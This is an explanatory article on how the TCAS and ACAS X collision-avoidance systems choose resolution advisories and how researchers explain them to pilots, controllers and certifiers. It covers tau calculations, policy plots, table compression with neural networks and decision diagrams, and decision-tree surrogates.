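# Explaining Automated Collision-Avoidance Advice to Pilots, Controllers and Other Operators

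## What a collision-avoidance advisory is and who needs it explained

An airborne collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, if one is about to come dangerously close, gives the pilot a short instruction for avoiding it, such as "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more". The pilot has a few seconds to act and is not given a reason for the instruction. In older systems, an engineer could, at least in principle, find the reason in a set of written rules. The newest systems take their advice from a large table of numbers that a computer worked out in advance, and some experimental versions take it from a neural network. Anyone who inspects the table or the network finds only numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain the advice to the people who must follow, supervise or approve it.

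### The last layer of separation

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection that keep aircraft apart. The first is planning, which assigns odd altitudes to eastbound flights and even altitudes to westbound ones so that aircraft flying in opposite directions do not share a level. The second is air traffic control, in which controllers give instructions during the flight to keep aircraft apart. In less structured airspace, such as the circuit around an airfield without a control tower, pilots instead avoid each other by looking out of the window. The third layer is collision avoidance, which is for cases in which planning and control have both failed. It acts mainly in the final minute before a possible collision, and it runs independently of the controllers so that their mistakes do not carry over into it.

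The aircraft that carries the system is the "own aircraft", and the one it must avoid is the "intruder". As the intruder approaches, the pilot may receive two kinds of warning. A traffic alert helps the pilot to notice the intruder and find it by eye, but requires no manoeuvre. If the threat grows, the system issues a resolution advisory (RA), which is an instruction to make a specific manoeuvre ("climb") or avoid one ("do not climb"). On airliners these advisories are vertical, because large aircraft manoeuvre better up and down than sideways and a climb or descent leaves them on their route. The direction of the advisory, up or down, is its "sense".

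Pilot procedures give a collision-avoidance advisory priority over a controller's instructions, and a controller who learns that an aircraft is responding to an advisory must stop giving that aircraft separation guidance. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted the advisory in their own cockpit.

### How TCAS chooses an advisory

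Two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led the United States to require large aircraft to carry a collision-avoidance system. Airlines widely adopted the resulting Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) from the mid-1990s. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, now requires it on aircraft that have more than 19 seats or weigh more than 5,700 kg.

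TCAS is rule-based. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines at their present speeds. If the time until their closest approach and the predicted distance between them fall below certain thresholds, it issues an alert or an advisory. Katz and colleagues reduce the choice of advisory to two steps.

1. TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent. For each it assumes that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then changes vertical speed at a constant acceleration. It takes the sense that leaves more height between the two aircraft at their closest approach.
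2. TCAS then projects each advisory of that sense, with the same five-second delay, and issues the weakest one that gives enough separation.

In this example, the sense is down and the required separation is 400 ft. TCAS compares four advisories: limit the climb to 500 ft/min, do not climb, descend at 1,500 ft/min, and descend at 2,500 ft/min. The two climb restrictions leave less than 400 ft. Descending at 1,500 ft/min gives at least 400 ft, so the steeper descent is unnecessary. Anyone with the numbers can explain the result in one sentence: going down gave more separation than going up, and this was the gentlest advisory that gave at least 400 ft.

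The real logic has many more rules and parameters, including rules for strengthening, weakening or reversing an advisory the pilot already has, and a rule that withholds advisories when the intruder's track is too uncertain.

### Why engineers gave up the rules

In simulations, TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond. But it was criticised for issuing too many alerts. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reported that more than 80 per cent of its alerts concerned aircraft that were safely and intentionally separated. Traffic had grown denser since the 1990s, particularly around airports, and rules that suited the older airspace produced alerts that pilots did not need. Frequent false alarms distract crews and may lead them to distrust real ones.

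Fixing this within the rules proved difficult. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described logic that people had developed by hand over many years and that included rules whose justification nobody could recover. An attempt to correct one part had caused unexpected effects in others. Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, told a safety forum in 2014 that only "a small set of people" really understood the code. TCAS was therefore not transparent, because few people could follow how its rules worked together, even though they could read them.

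Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers instead model how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and state which outcomes to avoid and how important it is to avoid each one. A computer would then derive the logic. They also foresaw that an engineer might not be able to understand this logic directly, so confidence in it would have to rest on the soundness of the method that produced it. Most of the research on explaining these systems stems from this drawback.

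### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The successor is ACAS X, a family of systems built on that proposal. Its designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a problem in which someone must make a series of choices without knowing exactly how things will turn out. It has four parts:

- the states, meaning all the situations that can arise, which the system describes by a handful of quantities such as the relative altitude of the intruder and the time left;
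- the actions, which are the available advisories, including none;
- the transition probabilities, which state how likely each next situation is, given the present one and the advisory, and which allow for an intruder that speeds up or slows down at random and a pilot who may respond late;
- the costs, which are very large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

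A computer solves this problem backwards in time, by a technique with the name dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of possible collision, where the cost of each situation is plain: high if the aircraft are in the same place, zero if they are not. It then moves one step earlier. For each situation there, and for each advisory, it looks at the situations that could come next, weights the cost of each by its probability, and adds the results to whatever the advisory itself costs. In symbols,

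Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where Q is the expected cost of advisory a in situation s, C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ follows, the sum runs over all such situations, and V(s′) is the cost of the cheapest advisory in s′, which the computer already knows from the step before. It repeats this, one step earlier each time, until it has covered the whole period. (Katz and colleagues write in terms of rewards to maximise, which amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed.)

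The values of Q make up the cost table, which the manufacturer loads into the aircraft. About once a second during flight, the system looks up the current situation, reads the cost of each advisory and issues the one with the lowest cost. In Castle's illustration, giving no advisory has a cost of 0.8 and levelling off has a cost of 0.1, so the pilot would hear an instruction to level off. Because sensors are imperfect, the system actually averages the costs over a set of possible situations, weighted by the probability of each. It also adds some costs during the flight that the table cannot contain, for instance to discourage a descent close to the ground.

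The relative costs determine how readily the system issues an advisory. Castle gave a cost of 1 to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally, and 0.01 to an alert. Suppose, with invented probabilities and a single decision, that the chance of a near collision is 5 per cent without an advisory and 1 per cent with one. Issuing no advisory then costs 0.05, while issuing one costs 0.02 (0.01 for the alert and 0.01 for the remaining risk), so the system issues it. If the chances are 0.5 and 0.1 per cent, the costs are 0.005 without an advisory and 0.011 with one, so the system doesn't issue it. With these costs, an advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. ACAS X reduces nuisance alerts in this way, and in the simulations that Castle presented it issued 30 to 40 per cent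 fewer advisories than TCAS.

The aims of ACAS X are easier to state than those of TCAS because they are a short list of penalties. Individual advisories are harder to explain. The table entry for a given situation summarizes a vast number of possible futures, and the table does not record which of them determined the advice.

### Where ACAS X stands at the end of 2026

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, uses the same vertical advisories as TCAS. The versions for larger drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and rotorcraft (Xr) add instructions to turn, and their vertical advisories are gentler because these aircraft don't climb or descend as well as airliners.

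Xa is the furthest along. RTCA, the US standards body, publishes its technical standard, DO-385A, and the FAA's order TSO C-219 sets out what manufacturers must do to comply. ICAO has accepted Xa as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1, the current version. Europe followed with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025), which took effect on 10 March 2025. The trade publication FlightGlobal called it the first major change to Europe's rules on this equipment since 2015. Turbine-powered aeroplanes that are above 5,700 kg or authorised to carry more than 19 passengers must now have either TCAS 7.1 or ACAS Xa. Operators don't have to replace a working TCAS, and the requirement doesn't apply to unmanned aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) noted in its draft of the rule that Xa was the only version with proven equivalence to TCAS in European airspace. EUROCONTROL,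 the European air traffic organisation, likewise lists the forthcoming versions as not yet approved there in its guide to these systems.

The number of airliners flying with Xa is harder to establish. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, writes that it is replacing TCAS as airlines renew their avionics, but he names no airline and gives no count. He also writes that current installations compress the table into neural networks. Katz and colleagues describe such networks only as a subject of research, and they are the more reliable source because several of them work at the laboratory that developed the system.

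The version for rotorcraft has drawn attention since January 2025, when a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington although TCAS had performed as intended. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that congressional leaders reached a deal in December 2026 on the ROTOR Act, which would require aircraft to carry receivers for other aircraft's position broadcasts by 2031. The bill still awaited a vote on 7 December.

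### Who needs an explanation, and how long they have

A pilot who receives a resolution advisory has the least time of anyone to read an explanation. An aircraft descending at 1,500 ft/min drops 25 ft each second, so a pilot who spent ten extra seconds reading would lose 250 ft of separation, more than half of the 400 ft in the example above.

Controllers have somewhat more time, because they work before the final minute and their software advises them on conflicts that are still some way off. A remote pilot may also have a little longer, especially where the drone flies the manoeuvre by itself and the pilot only has to watch and, if necessary, override it. Both can use an explanation if it is brief.

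Engineers, certifiers and investigators have at least days, and often months, for their work. Tuning ACAS X alone took 15 months. They also have better material to work with, because TCAS and ACAS X both broadcast a record of every resolution advisory and the intruder that prompted it, and organisations on the ground collect these records to look for faults. Their question is usually different from that of a pilot, who wants to know whether to descend now. A certifier, for example, wants to know whether there is any situation in which the system would send an aircraft the wrong way.

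EASA draws a similar line in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024). It defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. It names four groups who need this: developers, certifiers, users, and those who analyse afterwards what the system did. It sorts them into two categories. "Operational" explainability is for end users, such as pilots and controllers, and should help them anticipate the system, understand its actions and trust it to the right degree. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for everyone else. EASA groups accident investigators with developers because both want a detailed view of the inner workings, including the model's limits, where it performs badly and how its inputs lead to its outputs.

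The guidance fits ACAS X imperfectly because it addresses systems that learn from data, whereas dynamic programming computes the ACAS X cost table from a model that engineers wrote. A neural network trained to reproduce the table would fit more clearly. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comment in June. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to automation with little or no human involvement.

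EASA's guidance on timing, however, applies to any advisory, whatever produces it. EASA states that in a time-critical situation the end user neither needs a real-time explanation nor would benefit from one. The explanation can come afterwards, or beforehand in training. EASA calls the latter "latent explainability", because pilots who have learned how a system works can supply the reason for its advice themselves. An explanation that takes five minutes to read may therefore work well in a simulator session or a debriefing, even though it is useless during an encounter.

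## Time to collision, altitude and the shape of the policy

Pilots can use their training to explain an advisory only if the training covered what the advisory depends on. In ACAS X, the vertical logic, which produces climb and descend instructions, bases its advice on only five quantities, and the horizontal logic, which produces turn instructions, uses seven.

### The inputs

Some versions of ACAS X are not public, so researchers often study two simplified, open-source systems. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) presented both in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. They are modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. The systems use the same inputs as the real logic, but over narrower ranges, and each input takes a limited number of values so that the table is finite.

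| Logic | Input | Meaning | Values in the simplified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Relative altitude (h) | Intruder's altitude minus own altitude | −8,000 to 8,000 ft (65 values) |
| Vertical | Own vertical rate | How fast the own aircraft climbs or descends | −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min (39) |
| Vertical | Intruder's vertical rate | The same for the intruder | −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min (39) |
| Vertical | Tau | Seconds until horizontal separation is lost | 0 to 40 s (41) |
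| Vertical | Previous advisory | The last instruction, or none | 9 |
| Horizontal | Range | Distance to the intruder | 0 to 50,000 ft (32) |
| Horizontal | Bearing | Direction of the intruder, measured from the own aircraft's nose | −180° to 180° (41) |
| Horizontal | Relative heading | Intruder's heading minus own heading | −180° to 180° (41) |
| Horizontal | Own speed | Horizontal speed | 200 ft/s (1) |
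| Horizontal | Intruder's speed | Horizontal speed | 185 ft/s (1) |
| Horizontal | Tau | Seconds until vertical separation is lost | 0 to 80 s (81) |
| Horizontal | Previous advisory | The last instruction, or none | 5 |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives about 36 million situations for VerticalCAS and 22 million for HorizontalCAS.

Every input except the previous advisory describes where the aircraft are or how they are moving. The policy needs the previous advisory because the penalties for strengthening or reversing an advisory depend on what the pilot has already heard, so two encounters with identical geometry can receive different advice. The previous advisory also indicates what the aircraft is about to do. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, represented a short delay by having the own aircraft respond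 each second to the previous advisory instead of the new one. In their model, an aircraft with an advisory accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time.

### Why the systems measure time

Tau refers to several measures, all used because distance alone is a poor indicator of danger. Two aircraft on a collision course 3 nautical miles apart will meet in 18 seconds if they are closing at 600 knots (nautical miles per hour), and in three minutes if they are closing at 60.

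The FAA, in its booklet on TCAS version 7.1, credits John S. Morrell of the manufacturer Bendix with the idea of using time instead. Suppose that the aircraft are a distance r apart and that this distance shrinks at a constant closing speed c. After a time t the distance is r − ct, which reaches zero when t = r/c. So

tau = r / c

TCAS also calculates a vertical tau by dividing the difference in altitude by the vertical closing speed. It may issue a resolution advisory once the horizontal tau falls below a threshold, which rises with altitude from 15 seconds just above 1,000 ft to 35 seconds above 20,000 ft.

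The simple formula fails when aircraft are close together but closing slowly. If they are 0.5 nautical miles (about 3,000 ft) apart and closing at 20 knots, tau is 0.5/20 of an hour, or 90 seconds, which is far above every TCAS threshold. Tau would not fall to 25 seconds until they were about 850 ft apart. The 90 seconds is also correct only if the closing speed stays constant. If one aircraft accelerated towards the other at a third of g, they would meet in about 21 seconds.

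TCAS therefore uses a modified tau. Engineers chose a minimum distance, DMOD, and changed the formula to

modified tau = (r − DMOD²/r) / c

with a value of zero whenever r is less than DMOD. At long range the extra term hardly matters. For aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 500 knots, the simple tau is 36 seconds and the modified tau, with a DMOD of 0.55 nautical miles, is 35.6. At short range it matters a great deal. In the slow encounter above, the result depends on altitude, because DMOD does. Between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, DMOD for a resolution advisory is 0.55 nautical miles, so the aircraft are already inside it and modified tau is zero. Between 2,350 and 5,000 ft, DMOD is 0.35 nautical miles and modified tau is 46 seconds. This is about half of the simple value but still above the threshold of 20 seconds for that band, so TCAS would issue no resolution advisory yet.

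The repair has a weakness, which Kuchar (2006) explained in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*. TCAS treats modified tau as the earliest time at which a collision could happen and simple tau as the latest. It projects the altitudes of both aircraft to the start and end of this window and uses the smaller of the two vertical gaps, or zero if the aircraft cross in altitude in between. But modified tau only roughly approximates the earliest time, and at close range and low closing speed it can be more than 20 seconds too short. In one of Kuchar's examples, the window lasts about 13 seconds when it should last a quarter of a second. TCAS may then project a crossing that would not happen within the correct window, and choose the wrong sense. In one simulated encounter, it issued a descent, both aircraft descended together, and the result was a near mid-air collision.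 With an exact formula, it issued a climb that worked.

Engineers had known since 1998 that the formula was inaccurate, and simulations in 2005 revealed these near collisions. In Kuchar's simulations, replacing it with the exact formula helped in slow encounters at high altitude but slightly raised the overall risk. Kuchar knew of no such case in actual operations and concluded that nobody yet had a robust solution. Because the formula is inaccurate, an explanation such as "the intruder was 20 seconds away" can match what TCAS calculated and still be wrong about the encounter.

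### One number for the horizontal geometry

In the vertical logic of ACAS X, tau is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, which VerticalCAS defines as coming within 500 ft of each other. Tau is the only input that describes the horizontal geometry, and Katz and colleagues explain that this keeps the table small enough to compute. A climb or descent does not change where the aircraft are going horizontally, so the designers combined everything the vertical logic cannot control into this one number. The horizontal logic likewise reduces the vertical geometry to the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

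VerticalCAS needs 36 million entries with tau. If it stored range, bearing and relative heading instead, using the HorizontalCAS grid and keeping both speeds constant, it would need about 48 billion.

The drawback is that quite different encounters share one table entry. For example, one intruder might approach head-on from 5.1 nautical miles away at a closing speed of 900 knots, while another overtakes from 0.6 nautical miles behind at a closing speed of 90 knots. Both will be within 500 ft horizontally in 20 seconds. If their altitudes and vertical rates also match, the table gives the same advice for both. But if the aircraft pass directly above one another, the head-on intruder stays within 500 ft horizontally for less than a second, while the overtaking one stays there for almost seven. An intruder flying alongside at the same speed could stay there indefinitely, so when Julian and Kochenderfer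 analysed the safety of VerticalCAS, they had to check that vertical separation would last indefinitely after tau reached zero.

### A worked encounter

The following encounter is simple enough to calculate by hand. The own aircraft is flying level. The intruder is 250 ft above it and descending at 600 ft/min, or 10 ft per second. Tau is 20 seconds, and there is no previous advisory.

If neither aircraft changes course, the intruder descends 200 ft in those 20 seconds and passes 50 ft above the own aircraft. That is a near mid-air collision if the aircraft are also within 500 ft horizontally.

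Now suppose the pilot waits five seconds after an advisory, then instantly starts climbing or descending at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). In the remaining 15 seconds, the own aircraft moves 375 ft vertically. If it descends, it will be 375 + 50 = 425 ft below the intruder. If it climbs, it will be 375 − 50 = 325 ft above. The simplified TCAS rule selects the sense with the larger gap, so it advises a descent.

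Real aircraft need time to change vertical speed. The FAA gives the standard response as an acceleration of a quarter of g. Accounting for this reduces both figures by about 39 ft and does not affect the choice.

TCAS also tries to avoid advisories that take the own aircraft through the intruder's altitude, which the simplified rule leaves out. If the sense that avoids crossing gives the required separation, TCAS chooses it even when the other sense would give more. This makes no difference in the worked encounter, because the own aircraft starts below the intruder and a descent keeps it there. But if the intruder started 180 ft above instead of 250 ft, it would pass 20 ft below the own aircraft's present level. Climbing would then give 395 ft of separation and descending 355 ft, so the simplified rule would give a climb. TCAS would give a descent, because below 5,000 ft it requires 300 ft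 of separation at closest approach, and a descent provides that without crossing.

ACAS X allows for many possible paths of the intruder, and the gaps differ a great deal between them:

| Own aircraft | Intruder continues at 600 ft/min | Intruder levels off at once | Intruder descends at 1,200 ft/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 50 ft | 250 ft | 150 ft |
| Descends after 5 s | 425 ft | 625 ft | 225 ft |
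| Climbs after 5 s | 325 ft | 125 ft | 525 ft |

A climb is better if the intruder descends faster, but much worse if it levels off. The rule assumes a single path, so its answer can't be used to predict what ACAS X would advise.

The encounter also shows why the vertical logic has separate inputs for the two vertical rates. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler controller whose only vertical-rate input is the intruder's rate relative to the own aircraft. Such a controller cannot distinguish the worked encounter from one in which the intruder is level, 250 ft above, and the own aircraft is climbing towards it at 600 ft/min. In both, the gap shrinks by 10 ft each second and the aircraft pass 50 ft apart if neither reacts. But an advisory sets the own aircraft's vertical rate, and in the second encounter that aircraft climbs another 50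 ft before the pilot responds. Descending would then give a separation of 575 ft and climbing only 175 ft, compared with 425 and 325 ft in the worked encounter.

### Policy plots and their two notches

A policy plot maps part of a policy. To draw one, engineers hold every input constant except two, usually tau and relative altitude, and colour each point by the advisory the policy gives there. Katz and colleagues show two such plots for an illustrative policy with three options: climb, descend and no advisory. Both aircraft are level in the first plot, and the own aircraft is climbing in the second. The advisories form a block around the intruder, with descents on one side of its altitude and climbs on the other. The block has notches where the policy gives no advisory, which a reader might not expect.

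One notch appears in both plots just before the collision, when it is too late for a climb or a descent to separate the aircraft. Under the worked encounter's assumptions, an aircraft at the same altitude as its intruder needs nine seconds to open a gap of 100 ft: five for the pilot to react and four to climb or descend at 25 ft/s. With less time than that, an advisory would add a small penalty without preventing the collision, so the policy gives none. The boundary is less sharp in ACAS X, because its model gives the pilot some chance of responding in each second instead of a fixed delay. Almost everywhere else, the absence of an advisory means that the pilot doesn't need to act, but in this notch it means that no action would help. VerticalCAS calls this option "clear of conflict", which would seriously mislead anyone in the notch.

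The other notch is at the opposite end of the block, where there is still plenty of time. It appears when both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude. A collision looks likely if they both continue, but a small change could take the intruder above or below the own aircraft. In the model behind VerticalCAS, the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to an eighth of g. One second of this changes its vertical speed by 4 ft/s, which puts it about 120 ft higher or lower 30 seconds later. An early advisory might send the own aircraft in the same direction as the intruder and then have to be reversed. Waiting a few seconds does little harm by comparison and usually makes it clear which way to go. Katz and colleagues describe no such notch in the plot with the climbing aircraft, presumably because the climb already makes one direction the better choice.

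The summary "the system alerts when a collision is likely" is wrong in both notches. The plot shows these exceptions, and the method that produced the table explains them. This is a good reason to use policy plots in training, but their limits become clear when one tries to cover the whole policy with them.

### Whether a policy that anyone can inspect is understood

Anyone can download the VerticalCAS code, compute the table in a few minutes and look up any entry. But each plot of tau against relative altitude covers only one combination of own vertical rate, intruder vertical rate and previous advisory, so there are 39 × 39 × 9 = 13,689 plots. Someone who looked at each for ten seconds would need 38 hours and would probably not remember much of what they saw.

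Even then, the plots would show only single decisions, and some faults arise from a sequence of them. Julian and Kochenderfer found one when they tested a neural-network version of VerticalCAS against level intruders. They proved that no near collision was possible if the pilot responded at once and the accelerations stayed within certain limits. With a delay of three seconds, near collisions became possible because the network kept reversing its advice. For instance, it might advise a descent below an intruder while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb. The pilot's aircraft would then pass above the intruder, and the network would switch to a climb just as the pilot began to descend. Each piece of advice made sense when it was given. Preventing a second reversal solved the problem.

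Engineers have looked for more compact forms of the table, mainly because it needs more memory than many aircraft computers have. Their results also show how much a policy can be compressed and what is lost in the process.

A neural network reduces storage the most. Julian and Kochenderfer trained 40 small networks to reproduce the costs in the HorizontalCAS table, with a heavier penalty for errors that could change which advisory is best. Storage fell from 40.6 MB to 442 KB, and the networks gave the same advice as the table 97.9 per cent of the time. For VerticalCAS, storage fell from 1.22 GB to 103 KB, with the same advice 94.9 per cent of the time. The VerticalCAS comparison favours the networks, because they covered only level intruders and had no input for the intruder's vertical rate, so they could not represent the worked encounter.

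A network is also harder to map than a table because it gives an answer for every point in a continuous space, while a plot shows only sampled points. Katz, Julian and colleagues point to a region of their plot that seems to contain only "climb at 1,500 ft/min", but note that the plot cannot guarantee this. They checked with a verification program that determines which advisories a network can give anywhere inside a box of situations. They split any box with more than one possible advisory into smaller boxes, down to a minimum size. This took 11 minutes for the full model, compared with an estimated four and a half hours using small boxes everywhere. The resulting map reliably shows where the advice changes, but doesn't explain why.

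A high overall percentage of matching advice may also hide poor agreement in situations that call for a manoeuvre. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five widely used ACAS Xu networks with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched 92 to 99 per cent of the entries that call for no manoeuvre, but only 57 to 70 per cent of those that call for one. Julian and Kochenderfer describe the networks in this line of research as prototypes trained on an early version of the table, so part of the mismatch may come from a difference between versions. If 95 of every 100 situations needed no manoeuvre, a network that matched the table in 98 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the others would still score 96 per cent overall.

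The errors can be dangerous as well as numerous. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, looked for advisories after which no later advisory could prevent a near collision. Ordinary VerticalCAS networks matched the table about 94 to 97 per cent of the time, but gave such an advisory for roughly one input in 500. A network they designed to rule out these advisories gave none and matched the table about as often.

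Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without approximation by turning them into binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. They numbered the possible values of each input and wrote the numbers in binary, so that each question is about one binary digit. The answers to at most 30 questions determine whether a given advisory applies. Wherever two branches continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once, which saves a lot of space because neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory. Each of the five ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory, shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables for all of the roughly 90 million situations in each table.

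A person could not read these diagrams. Written as a computer program, they run to about 1.5 million lines, and a typical test might check the third binary digit of the number that stands for the intruder's bearing. But a computer can search them and either prove a general statement about the policy or find a situation in which it is false. Boniol and colleagues tested ten statements about what the ACAS Xu logic should do, which other researchers had earlier written down and proved for some of the prototype networks. Four of the ten were false for at least one of the five tables, and every counterexample was a genuine entry in the original table. The diagrams cannot show whether the tables or the experts' expectations are wrong in those places. This is awkward for anyone who wants to teach the policy, because people who knew the system well had summarised it in simple statements, and several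 of them were false.

Boniol and colleagues also infer from the diagrams that tau has little influence on the advisory compared with the other inputs. The order of the questions affects the size of a diagram, and the software that searched for a compact order put the digits of tau almost last. This evidence is indirect, since a compact order is not a ranking of importance, and it concerns the horizontal logic, where tau is the time until vertical separation is lost. Still, it suggests that explanations based on time to collision may suit climbs and descents better than turns.

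A safety net combines the two approaches. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, checked them against every table entry, and stored the correct answer for each error in a separate list. The system checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The networks were right for 99.65 per cent of the HorizontalCAS entries and 97.77 per cent of the VerticalCAS entries, and the complete systems took up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB respectively. The list takes up nearly all of the VerticalCAS system's space because it has to hold about 800,000 exceptions.

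The guarantee applies only to the situations in the table. Values in flight fall between the table's entries, and this system rounds to the nearest entry, whereas ACAS X interpolates between the costs of neighbouring ones. Christensen and colleagues warn that a full-scale version would be considerably larger, because ACAS X covers far more situations.

The two exact methods, decision diagrams and safety nets, store the best advisory for each situation but not the costs, so they don't show how much better it was or which advisory came second. ACAS X needs the costs when there are several intruders, because it combines the costs for each intruder before choosing an advisory. An explanation also needs them to show how close the decision was. In the worked encounter, a decision diagram would return one advisory and up to 30 answers about binary digits, none of which is a reason for descending.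 The original table would at least show whether climbing was nearly as good. To give people a description they can read, researchers have to accept one that is much shorter and sometimes wrong, as they do with the small models they build for this purpose.

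## Small models that imitate the policy

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to give the same advice as a policy, so that people can read the surrogate instead. Decision trees are the most common kind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that build surrogates, 17 of which use a decision tree.

A decision tree is a flow chart in which each inner node holds a question about the situation, such as whether the intruder is above. The answer determines which branch to follow, and the path ends at a leaf, which gives the advice. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats trees as easy to explain because the explanation is the list of answers from the root to the leaf. Researchers also use trees to classify accidents, which is a different task from copying a policy.

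The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity:

fidelity = situations in which the surrogate and the policy give the same advice / all situations compared

A surrogate's measured fidelity, or how closely its advice matches the policy's, depends on which situations the comparison includes. Fidelity also differs from performance, because a surrogate might keep aircraft apart as well as the policy does while giving different advice. In that case, the surrogate's reasons would not explain the policy's advice.

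### A soft decision tree for air traffic

In *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022) built surrogates for neural networks that keep aircraft apart by changing their speed. At each radar update, every 12 seconds, a network selects whether each aircraft speeds up, slows down or holds its speed. The networks learned by trial and error, with penalties for letting aircraft get too close and for each change of speed. They perform an air traffic control task, so the surrogates do not explain last-minute climbs and descents.

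The method has four steps.

1. Run the network in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, and record each situation together with the action the network chose. A situation consists of up to seven features for each of six aircraft (the own aircraft and five intruders), such as speed, distance to the destination and distance to an intersection.
2. Train a tree to predict the action from the situation. In the better version, the features first go through a rescaling step, so that differences in units do not distort their weights.
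3. For each new situation, follow the path through the tree from the root to a leaf.
4. At each node on the path, highlight the feature with the largest weight, whether positive or negative. A tree with three levels of nodes therefore highlights three features.

The tree is "soft" because of how its nodes work. In an ordinary tree, a node compares one feature with a threshold. In a soft tree, a node multiplies every feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into the probability of taking the left branch:

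p(s) = σ(β × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the features, w₁ to wₙ are the node's weights, and β sets how sharply the node separates left from right. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for each of the three actions.

In one example, an aircraft near an intersection slows down. The display highlights the aircraft's distance to its own destination, the third intruder's distance to its destination, and the distance to the closest intruder. A pilot would see why the closest intruder matters. Guo and colleagues suggest that the aircraft's distance to its own destination reflects its goal of getting there. But aircraft in the simulation stay on fixed routes, so distance to the destination also shows where an aircraft is, for instance whether it has already passed the intersection. If the tree uses the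 distance that way, the label "distance to destination" poorly explains why the aircraft slows down.

Guo and colleagues measured fidelity in two simulated sectors, A and B, with several intersections and dense traffic. They copied two networks, D2MAV-NC and D2MAV-A, and compared soft trees with ordinary ones. These are the percentages for trees with one to six levels of nodes, with rescaling in the soft trees:

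| Sector | Network | Tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D2MAV-NC | Soft | 46.6 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| A | D2MAV-NC | Ordinary | 42.9 | 72.6 | 76.6 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| A | D2MAV-A | Soft | 68.5 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| A | D2MAV-A | Ordinary | 69.3 | 67.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 76.4 |
| B | D2MAV-NC | Soft | 88.9 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
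| B | D2MAV-NC | Ordinary | 71.4 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| B | D2MAV-A | Soft | 57.5 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| B | D2MAV-A | Ordinary | 44.7 | 48.4 | 59.3 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 71.3 |

The soft trees did better in all but one of these comparisons. Fidelity also depended heavily on the network. In sector A, a six-level soft tree matched D2MAV-NC 95.8 per cent of the time but D2MAV-A only 78.2 per cent. For D2MAV-A, adding levels beyond three did not improve fidelity. Guo and colleagues suggest that a deeper tree may have too many weights for training to set them all well.

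Apart from the ordinary trees, the only baseline is random guessing, which would score 33.3 per cent with three actions. This baseline is weak, because a surrogate that always gave the network's most common action could score much higher. In sector B, a soft tree with a single node and two leaves matched D2MAV-NC 88.9 per cent of the time. If each leaf always gives its most likely action, the tree gives at most two of the three actions, so the network can have chosen the remaining one in at most 11.1 per cent of the situations.

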